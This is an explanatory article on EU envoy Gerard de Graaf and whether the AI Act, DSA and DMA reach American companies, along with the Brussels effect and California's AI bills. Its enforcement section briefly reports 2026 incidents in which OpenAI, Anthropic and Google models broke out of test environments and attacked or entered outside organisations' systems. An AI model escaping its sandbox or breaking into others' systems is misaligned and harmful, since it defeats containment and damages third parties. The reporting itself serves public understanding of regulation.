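# Gerard de Graaf on the reach of the EU AI Act beyond Europe and the Brussels effect

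## Gerard de Graaf, his office and the laws he explains

Gerard de Graaf is a Dutch official of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU). Since September 2022 he has headed the EU's office in San Francisco as senior envoy for digital to the United States. He explains EU digital laws, chiefly the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), to American companies and lawmakers. His interviews and hearings keep returning to why a law made in Brussels should bind a company in California. He answers that EU law governs what a company does in the EU, wherever it has its head office. He has given that answer about different laws at different times, and the laws differ enough that it matters which one he meant.

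### Career and post

De Graaf studied economic geography in Amsterdam and European economics and law in Leuven. He then worked for the Benelux Economic Union and for the secretariat of Schengen, the European agreement on free movement. He joined the Commission in 1991, according to the biography *Gerard de Graaf* by Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre in Colorado. From 1997 to 2001 he was trade counsellor at the Commission's delegation in Washington. He recalled in MLex's *EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech* (2022) that American executives of that time kept telling him they answered only to their shareholders. He thinks scandals have since changed their minds.

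He later worked in DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, on telecoms, copyright and cyber security before becoming the director responsible for the DSA and the DMA. He also co-chaired two of the ten working groups of the Trade and Technology Council, where EU and US officials coordinated policy.

De Graaf was less directly involved in the AI Act than in the DSA and the DMA. He told a California Assembly committee in February 2024 that he had also worked on the AI Act (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024), but his biography lists only the DSA and the DMA as laws he was responsible for. So he probably speaks about those two as the official in charge, and about the AI Act as a well-informed colleague of the people who led that work.

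He appears to still hold the post. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, lists him as head on the office's web page, where the latest news is of a visit in late May 2026. He spoke in that role earlier that month, at the celebrations the service described in *Europe Day 2026 in San Francisco* (2026). The EU's "AI envoy" is a separate position, for which the EU chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as Stan (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*.

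### What the office does

The EU opened the San Francisco office on 1 September 2022, after promising closer cooperation on technology at a summit with the United States the year before. It had had no formal presence in Silicon Valley since the 1990s. In a CNBC profile available on Newsio as *This Dutchman moved to San Francisco a year ago*, de Graaf remarked that somebody with "infinite wisdom" had decided to leave just as the internet boom began. He started with one colleague, and the team had five members by March 2023, according to *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (Wanat, 2023). The office shares premises with the Irish consulate and reports to the EU delegation in Washington.

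The staff of the EU office in San Francisco report to Brussels on technology and politics on the West Coast. They also explain European legislation to the people it affects, partly through public sessions called "Brussels to the Bay". The EEAS's archive *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024) includes a session on the AI Act on 14 December 2023, less than a week after negotiators had agreed on its main points. Another, on the DMA, was on 5 March 2024, two days before the first companies had to comply. De Graaf said in the EU Cyber Direct interview *From Westphalia to San Francisco* that he sees the large technology companies one at a time because they dislike talking in front of competitors. The office also looks for American investors for European start-ups. Several went through a pilot programme in its first months, and all of them raised money.

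De Graaf's office has no power to enforce anything. "We are not here to enforce. We are not here to write fines," he told MLex a few weeks after arriving. He told EU Cyber Direct that the office was no "sheriff outpost" and that departments in Brussels do the enforcing. DG CONNECT enforces the DSA, he said, and enforces the DMA together with the competition department.

Enforcement of the AI Act is more scattered. Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* explains that authorities in the 27 member states handle most of it, while an AI Office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models. A Californian firm selling recruitment software in Germany would therefore normally deal with a German regulator. OpenAI would deal with the AI Office over the models behind ChatGPT.

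De Graaf does this work as an EU official, and the EEAS lists promoting EU standards, regulations and governance models among his office's aims. At the office's opening, Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, spoke of driving a global digital transformation built on democratic values and standards, according to CDE Almería's *EU opens new office in San Francisco to reinforce its digital diplomacy*. Critics object to this aim, including the R Street Institute in *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*.

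At the Assembly hearing of February 2024, Ashkan Soltani, who then ran California's privacy agency and testified beside de Graaf, began by saying that his opinions were his own. De Graaf did not open with such a disclaimer, and he spoke throughout of what "we" had decided and what the EU believed. His remarks are good evidence of the Commission's position but weaker evidence of how a court would read the law.

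His forecasts are more his own, and they can be wrong. In September 2022 he expected the DMA to cover between 10 and 15 companies, but a year later the Commission designated six.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. De Graaf introduces it to Americans as product safety law, like the rules for lawnmowers and dishwashers. As he explained to the committee, legislators write the essential requirements, industry bodies turn these into technical standards, and a company shows that it complies by meeting the standards. The company certifies itself when the risks are lighter, but an outside body supervised by public authorities checks the product when they are more serious.

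Whether the Act applies depends first on its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer, from the input they receive, how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the main criterion. De Graaf told the committee that a program makes an inference when it judges from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, whereas a simple spell-checker only looks words up and a spreadsheet's sum function only adds. He said a credit scorecard with fixed criteria doesn't make inferences either, but a system that does infer a person's creditworthiness is among the Act's high-risk uses. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, systems still in development, and those that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

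The rest falls into four tiers of risk. The examples below come from de Graaf's (2024) slides in *Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee Informational Hearing*.

| Tier | Example | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social credit scoring | Ban |
| High risk | Tools that screen job applicants' résumés | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity check before sale |
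| Limited risk | Customer service chatbots | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties |

De Graaf estimated that the Act effectively regulates only 10 or 15 per cent of AI, though he gave no source for the figure. The Act places its main duties on the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and lighter ones on the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned in *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) that the Act also covers some providers and deployers outside the EU.

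General-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many sorts of task and that companies build into chatbots and other products, have a chapter to themselves. The Commission's proposal of 2021 had none. ChatGPT appeared while the negotiations were under way, and the negotiators, in de Graaf's account, ended up expanding the text as they bargained over it. A provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation;
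- inform the companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places further duties on providers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

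The general-purpose rules in this chapter apply to a model because of what it can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. They don't fit one of de Graaf's standard claims, which he made to the committee, that the EU regulates uses of AI and leaves the technology itself alone. That claim does fairly describe the four tiers.

The maximum fine depends on the breach. For large companies, it is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide turnover: €35 million or 7 per cent for banned practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities false information. A Californian company's American sales therefore count towards the maximum.

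The Act applies in stages. De Graaf told the committee that it would start to apply around the beginning of May 2024, but it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first rules started to apply six months later.

- **2 February 2025:** the bans.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for new general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's power to fine the providers of those models and, on the original timetable, most of the high-risk rules.
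- **2 August 2027:** on the original timetable, the rules for high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The dates for the high-risk rules are no longer reliable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and by early June 2026 Stan was referring to a rollback of the Act some weeks earlier.

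### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The DSA requires online platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and to explain why they take content down. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue.

The DMA lists what the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers", must and must not do. For example, they must let users install apps from outside the platform's own store. The Commission decides which companies are gatekeepers, mainly from their financial size and number of users, and can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

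Both laws thus put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies, most of them American. Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on what a system does, so a start-up with ten employees can fall under its strictest rules while a very large company's spam filter does not. De Graaf's remarks about one law do not apply automatically to another. When he told MLex in 2022 that Silicon Valley recognised the negotiations were over, he meant the DSA and the DMA. The AI Act was still a draft, and its chapter on general-purpose models did not yet exist.

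### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market. In its de facto form, companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, usually because one product or procedure costs less than several. In its de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

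The usual example of both is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Technology companies adopted stricter protections for users to keep their access to some 450 million Europeans, according to a CalMatters report that Piedmont Exedra republished in 2024. Where they extended those protections to customers elsewhere, that was the de facto effect. California passed a privacy law of its own in 2018, and more than a dozen states followed. Timing alone would prove little, but Soltani told the reporter that the GDPR had done much to inspire his agency, which is direct testimony to the de jure kind. (The same report traces the term itself to the GDPR. Bradford's article is several years older.)

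Neither form is the same as legal reach. A company that gives its customers in Ohio the rights Europeans have under the GDPR does so by choice, and a Californian statute modelled on a European one binds people because California enacted it. The Brussels effect concerns everyone except the companies that EU law obliges, which are the subject of De Graaf's short answer.

### His public appearances

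Until the summer of 2023 de Graaf talked mostly about the DSA and the DMA. From early 2024 the AI Act took over.

- **27 September 2022:** interview with MLex, on the DMA and the DSA, with AI legislation only a passing mention.
- **Between late 2022 and mid-2023:** interview with EU Cyber Direct, mainly on the DSA and the DMA, with a few remarks on the AI Act.
- **31 March 2023:** interview with Wanat for the news site Sifted, on start-ups and investment.
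- **25 August 2023:** the CNBC profile that Newsio reposted, mainly on the DSA, with some remarks on the AI Act.
- **27 February 2024:** testimony to the California Assembly's privacy committee, on the AI Act. CalMatters' transcript has slips, such as "and Tropic" for the AI company Anthropic.
- **May 2024:** the report in Piedmont Exedra, on the AI Act and three Californian AI bills.
- **Probably 2024:** remarks in MLex's *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, on state AI bills and the AI Act.
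- **31 July 2024:** profile in the Daily Journal, *Meet Gerard de Graaf, the EU's man in California* (2024), on his visits to the state capital, Sacramento.
- **About September 2024:** podcast interview, *Brussels boots on the ground in San Francisco* from The Tech Brief, on the AI Act and a Californian AI bill.
- **6 October 2025:** panel in San Francisco, the Commonwealth Club's *Beyond the Myth* (2025), on AI regulation and the AI Act.

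## Which companies the EU rules reach, and whether that is extraterritorial

De Graaf gave his plainest answer on legal reach in the interview with EU Cyber Direct, in late 2022 or the first half of 2023. He had been describing politicians in Washington, some of whom accuse the EU of targeting American companies. In the interviewer's paraphrase, he stressed that the DSA and the DMA are not extraterritorial, because they apply only to activities within the EU's single market, and that European and Chinese companies must comply too.

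He does not appear to have said the same in public about the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. Extending his claim to the Act is a reasonable inference, since he presents it as product safety law, which binds anyone who sells the product in the EU. But parts of the Act's article on scope go further than his reasoning does.

### The argument, and three meanings of a word

His argument has three steps:

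1. A state may regulate its own market.
2. A company that serves users in the EU is active in the EU's market, wherever it keeps its offices and servers.
3. A rule about that activity is therefore a territorial rule.

Hardly anyone disputes a state's right to regulate its own market, as the United States does with foreign carmakers. It is harder to say when a company is active in a market. A company whose app has paying subscribers in Lyon clearly is, but one whose work reaches Europe through someone else may not be. The right to regulate a market also doesn't settle whether the rules are extraterritorial, because the EU can make access to its market depend on what a company does at home. The company must then change its behaviour in California to sell in France.

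People who call EU law "extraterritorial" may mean any of these:

- **Binding foreign firms:** a company from outside the EU has to obey the law.
- **Governing conduct abroad:** the law sets rules for things that people do outside the EU.
- **Having effects abroad:** the law changes what happens outside the EU, even though it requires nothing there.

When de Graaf denies that the EU's laws are extraterritorial, he means that they don't govern conduct abroad. He accepts that they bind foreign firms, and his point about Chinese companies depends on this. He also does not deny that the laws have effects abroad, since he mentioned a worldwide "Brussels effect" in the same interview.

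Lawyers often call a law "extraterritorial" simply because it binds foreign firms. The law firm Freshfields says the AI Act has "an extraterritorial scope" because it can apply to companies based outside the EU. De Graaf could agree with Freshfields about who must comply and still reject that label. Christopher Götz, a lawyer in Munich, is closer to de Graaf's view. He told Rossi, in *EU AI Act’s Next Phase Puts Pressure on Big Tech*, that the Act's reach depends on whether a provider targets the EU market, not on where it is based.

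### Article 2 of the AI Act

Article 2 lists the people and companies that the Act covers. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, they include:

- providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there, wherever the providers are based;
- deployers based in the EU;
- providers and deployers based elsewhere, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union";
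- importers, distributors and some manufacturers.

The provision on providers that sell in the EU fits de Graaf's argument exactly. The provision on output, Article 2(1)(c), does not require the company itself to be active in the EU.

If a Californian company sells a chatbot to people in France, it is a provider on the EU market, so the Act applies. The lawmakers' reason, given in recital 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), is a level playing field. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law.) The Act applies even if the company has no office in France, because recital 97 counts online access and downloads as ways of placing a model on the market. It can also apply when the company charges nothing. A developer that gives a model away under an open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, but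 it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. De Graaf's argument works well in this case. Some of the required work, such as testing a very powerful model before its first release, would still happen in California, but the same is true of most product rules, as when a Japanese carmaker tests its brakes in Japan.

The clause on output is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. Suppose a German bank sends loan applications to a firm in Texas, which scores them with its own AI system and sends back only the scores. Nobody has sold or used the system in the EU, yet it affects people there. Recital 22 describes such an arrangement and gives it as the reason for the rule. De Graaf could fairly reply that the Texan firm is active in the single market because it is selling a service to a German customer.

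That reply fails for a company with no European customers. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) imagines a Company A that uses AI to design a logo for a client in Morocco. The client later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On the law firm's reading, the logo is output and Company A is a deployer, so the Act applies to Company A even though it never knew the logo would be used in France. White & Case could see no way for it to prevent this.

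The recital is narrower than the article because it covers only output "intended to be used in the Union", which would exempt Company A. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law, but a recital cannot override clear wording in an article, and Article 2(1)(c) does not mention intention. It is hard to be sure which reading applies until a court decides. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* still had the words "is used in the Union" that September.

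The question hardly matters in practice for a logo, because designing logos is not a high-risk use and Company A would have few duties, if any. It would matter much more to a firm that ranks job applicants for an American employer if the employer passed the ranking to its office in Dublin.

The claim that the rules cover only activities in the single market is harder to defend on copyright. EU law lets authors and publishers reserve their rights against text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, except where it is for scientific research. The AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy that covers those reservations. Recital 106 applies this requirement "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. A company that collects web pages in Virginia and trains its model in Oregon, in ways that American law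 allows, might therefore still have to honour a French newspaper's opt-out.

The European Parliament and Council justified this rule on competition grounds, saying that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. De Graaf would presumably defend the rule as a condition of entry, which a company can avoid by staying out of the EU. That is true, but the condition covers what the company did in the United States before it had any European users, and the company can't easily train one model for Europe and another for everyone else. In substance, the rule regulates conduct abroad and is enforced through access to the EU market.

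It is fairly mild, because the phrase about jurisdictions appears in a recital and the duty is to have a policy. Recital 108 adds that the AI Office should check whether a provider has met its duties but should not go through the training data work by work.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions. These are temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and the authorities' prior approval. An American laboratory that tests a new model on its own computers would seem to be outside the Act's reach, even if it has millions of European customers for its older models.

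The rules are harder to apply to a model that a company finishes and then uses only in-house, for instance to write its own software. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external, but sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, if nobody's rights are affected, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house use is out of scope.

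So "any company serving EU users" is a rough guide to the AI Act's reach. It leaves out Company A and perhaps the laboratory that never releases its powerful model. It also includes companies that the Act does not cover. For example, a Californian retailer might ship shoes to customers in Spain and use AI to plan shifts at its Ohio warehouse. It serves EU users, but it is not a deployer based in the EU, and nobody uses the shift plan in the EU.

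### The House Judiciary reports on the DSA

The best-known American complaint in this area is about the DSA's effects abroad. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made it in staff reports of July 2025 and February 2026, both titled *The Foreign Censorship Threat*. They argue that large platforms generally have one set of terms for the whole world, so if the DSA makes a platform change those terms, European rules end up deciding what one American may post to another.

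The Commission rejects the charge of censorship, saying the DSA applies only to services in the EU. The committee's Democrats did not accept the charge either. At a hearing in September 2025, their senior member, Jamie Raskin, argued that the threat to Americans' free speech came from their own government.

The Commission's reply is much the same as de Graaf's and has the same limit. It addresses whether the EU governs conduct abroad, but the Republicans are mainly complaining about the effects of its rules. Both sides could be right, because the DSA may impose no duty on a post that a Texan writes for other Texans, and a platform may still choose to apply its European rules to that post, which would be the de facto Brussels effect. The Republicans would have a stronger case wherever Commission officials pressed a platform to change its terms worldwide when changing them for European users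 would have been enough.

Neither report is evidence about the AI Act. A platform can also hide a post in Europe and leave it up in America much more easily than a developer can remove a newspaper's articles from a model for European users only, so the AI Act's copyright rule is probably harder to confine to Europe than the DSA.

### Enforcement against American model providers

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, even before release, and to restrict their access to the market. The Office can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the EU. Apart from fines, its strongest measures thus work by closing the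 European market, much as de Graaf's account suggests. The Office has a small staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit a few days before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first big dispute is about testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). None of these models was serving a European customer at the time.

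The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, over a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its large pre-training run. By then it had sent providers formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

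Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when it had escaped from a test. In the same report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays, an unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

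Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording of Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release and has no exception for tests that go wrong. The Commission can point to the recitals, according to which systemic risks arise throughout a model's lifecycle and providers should manage them at every stage. It may also matter which model did the damage. Andrš notes that, by OpenAI's account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already using that model for its own work, the exemption may no longer have applied.

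Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He said the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on a market.

De Graaf also describes it that way, and the Commission's theory doesn't fit his reasoning well. In his account, a company comes under EU rules through its activity in the single market. The official's test is impact on that market, which an accident in a Californian laboratory can have even if nobody has offered Europeans anything. If the Commission wins on this ground, "only activities within the single market" will be too narrow a description of the AI Act, however well it describes the DSA and the DMA.

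The Commission can also use the Code of Practice. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies have done so. He was less sure about restricting a model's access to the market, because a provider can reply that it has shut that model down and now uses another. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI had already failed to file a report that the Act required after an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

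Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit any organisations based in the EU. They also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

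## Whether the AI Act would set a standard outside Europe

De Graaf has also talked about how EU law influences companies and governments that it does not bind. Some of these remarks are about what companies will do in Europe, and others are about what foreign legislators will do. Several concern the DSA and the DMA, not the AI Act.

### What he claimed

De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that the largest platforms were not fond of the DSA and the DMA, but "because the EU is very important for them, they will comply". He was predicting their conduct in Europe and did not say they would treat Americans the same way. Elsewhere in the interview, he said American agencies might come under pressure to act if the two laws gave Europeans benefits that Americans lacked. That could happen only if companies limited their changes to Europe.

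De Graaf was bolder about governments. Soon after he moved to California, he said that Japan, Korea, Australia and the United States were all interested in "taking elements from the European regulations", according to the think tank CEPA. He meant the DSA and the DMA, which he expected countries to copy as they had copied the GDPR. He told EU Cyber Direct about a worldwide Brussels effect and, inside the United States, a "California effect", in which many states follow California's lead. But he doubted that Americans would adopt the DSA and the DMA in full. He said that US law tends to deal with specific problems and that people who shared the EU's analysis might still prefer a different solution.

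MLex reported that de Graaf, discussing the AI Act before the California Assembly's privacy committee in February 2024, said the EU wanted to set the global standard for AI regulation, as it had for privacy.

### The "carbon copy" remark

De Graaf made his strongest claim about the AI Act and American policy in the EU Cyber Direct interview, where he called the US AI Bill of Rights "a carbon copy" of the AI Act and said the only difference was that the American text was voluntary.

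The Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, 18 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Blueprint has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should protect people's data. People should know when a system is in use and how it affects a decision about them, and they should be able to turn to a human instead. The draft AI Act had most of the same aims. It required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. It also required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot.

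"Carbon copy" fairly describes the Blueprint's aims, but the two texts work differently. The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, bans a few of them and makes providers check a high-risk product before they sell it. The Blueprint has no tiers and no list of banned uses. It calls for testing before a system goes into use, but sets up no formal procedure like the Act's for showing that a product complies. It focuses on the person affected by a decision and would let that person opt out of the automated system where appropriate, which the Act does not offer as a general right. The dates also don't show that the White House copied anything.

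### The California bills

De Graaf worked hardest in Sacramento. His slides for the February 2024 hearing put the AI Act's definition of an AI system beside that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues policy recommendations. The two definitions are nearly identical, and both treat inference as the defining feature. He later said that his office had worked on the definition with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, and Tom Umberg, who chaired the state Senate's judiciary committee. He argued that convergence would be "almost impossible" without similar definitions.

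In 2024, California adopted a definition of AI similar to the EU's in a bill, AB 2885. But *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, traces the wording to the OECD, and one added word, "engineered", to a US standards agency. It does not mention the AI Act. Umberg said his committee had drawn on federal agencies, the OECD and the EU. The EU and California probably have similar definitions because both started from the OECD's, although de Graaf's office may well have encouraged California's choice.

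In April 2024 he went to see Bauer-Kahan, Umberg and two other legislators, Scott Wiener and Buffy Wicks. He or other EU officials had made at least six such trips in two months, according to a CalMatters story republished as KQED's *How California and the EU Work Together to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. A European Parliament delegation had come in March. The German Marshall Fund's *Unlocking the California Effect*, an account by the delegation's organiser, says the EU office was instrumental in arranging meetings with legislators but had less contact with staff in the state's executive branch.

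In May de Graaf told CalMatters that three of the bills together made up "70%–80% of what we cover in the AI Act". He gave MLex a figure of about 80 per cent.

| Bill | What it would have required | Nearest part of the AI Act | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) | Impact assessments, and no discriminatory AI in areas such as jobs, housing and health care | High-risk uses | Bauer-Kahan withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment |
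| SB 1047 (Wiener) | Safety protocols, yearly audits and a means of shutting down the largest models | Models with systemic risk | Both chambers passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| AB 3211 (Wicks) | Labels on AI-generated content | Transparency duties | The Senate shelved it on 31 August |

He did not explain how he reached the figure. The bills touched on most of the Act's main subjects, so the figure is defensible as a count of topics. But they had no equivalent of the Act's ban on social scoring or its safety checks on products such as medical devices, and Bauer-Kahan's bill left out police use of AI. A count of legal duties would probably have been well below 70 per cent.

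None of the three bills became law. De Graaf was still pleased in early September, after two had failed and before the veto. He told CalMatters (2024) that California was a leader and that its progress in a year was "not an insignificant feat". Later that month, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only large models and ignored the context in which people used them (Williams, 2024, *California Legislative Session Roundup*). His objection is close to de Graaf's view that the EU regulates uses and not the technology.

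AB 2013, a bill on training data, was a better example for de Graaf than his three other bills. He pointed to convergence in the bill in September, and Newsom signed it. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on, and JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* matches this requirement to a similar one in Article 53 of the AI Act.

### Labelling, and influence in both directions

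Newsom also signed SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, which requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Wicks, whose own labelling bill had failed, wrote an amendment in 2025 that extended the law to online platforms and cameras. It also delayed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* cites two American lawyers who say the new date was meant to match the EU's.

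Some influence also ran from California to the EU. The three professors who chaired the European working group on marking AI content said California's AI transparency law had played "an instrumental role" in defining and negotiating the EU's rules. Their statement appears in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Josh Becker, the law's author, so it may overstate the law's role. Still, it supports de Graaf's 2024 remark to MLex that the exchange with California was "a two-way street".

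*California, EU align on AI transparency standards to verify content* (Miller, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in August 2026 called the result a de facto global standard. They may be right, because a hidden mark costs little to add everywhere and is now mandatory in two large markets. But the EU and California would have set this standard together, whereas Bradford's "Brussels effect" refers to the EU's "unilateral power" over global markets.

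### SB 53 and the California effect

Wiener later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The AI Act imposes many similar duties on developers of models with systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set reporting deadlines based on an incident's severity.

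Otherwise, the two laws have little in common. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a model provider with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million under the AI Act. SB 53 also has no high-risk tier and no bans, so it doesn't cover hiring software. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine tells most organisations that they need not worry about SB 53.

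Fine nonetheless writes that California has "once again followed suit". The EU's code and SB 53 may resemble each other for another reason. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before either existed, leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks.

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, which is the California effect de Graaf had in mind. California's record of influencing other states is mixed. Almost half the states modelled their data-breach laws on California's, according to the German Marshall Fund, but many of the states that later passed general privacy laws followed Virginia's version, on which technology companies had more influence. European ideas adopted in California can therefore fail to spread to other states.

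Colorado is the clearest case of a state following the EU. In 2024 it passed a law on high-risk AI in areas such as employment, lending and housing, after a group of legislators from several states had heard presentations from EU officials. MLex reported that the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, summed up the thinking as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". Colorado later postponed the law's start from February 2026.

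### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the de facto effect, the kind that needs no foreign government to copy anything:

- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to make rules and enforce them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them meets the others too.
- Companies can't escape the rules by moving, because the rules depend on where the customers are.
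- Companies can't easily keep a separate version for Europe (Bradford calls this "non-divisibility").

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, apply the conditions to the AI Act one by one. They think it clearly meets the first. They credit the EU with regulatory capacity for its decades of experience with product safety law, though the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit makes this capacity look less certain for the most advanced models. The Act is strict on high-risk systems and the most powerful models but asks little of other AI, so a company that complies with it could still break a tougher foreign law on, for example, recommendation systems. A company that still serves Europeans can't escape the Act by moving abroad, but a provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that its system poses no significant risk.

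The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, and it depends on cost. A firm keeps one worldwide version when running a separate EU version costs more than it saves. The figures in the next two paragraphs are invented to illustrate this.

A firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Following the EU's rules outside Europe would cost it €1 million a year, mostly for staff to oversee the rankings and test for bias. A separate European version costs €200,000 a year, because the firm already builds different models for different languages. It keeps two versions and saves €800,000 a year, and applicants outside Europe get none of the Act's protections.

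A second firm develops a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. To satisfy the EU, it leaves some material out of the training data. This makes the model slightly weaker, and the firm loses €5 million in sales outside the EU as a result. Training a second model with that material would cost €100 million, so the firm sells the same model everywhere.

Neither result holds for every rule or every product. The second firm could still add a notice or switch off a feature for European users at little cost. Some hiring tools are hard to split into European and non-European versions. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler gives the example of LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from users across the whole network, so changes made for Europe would tend to affect everyone.

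### The forecasts

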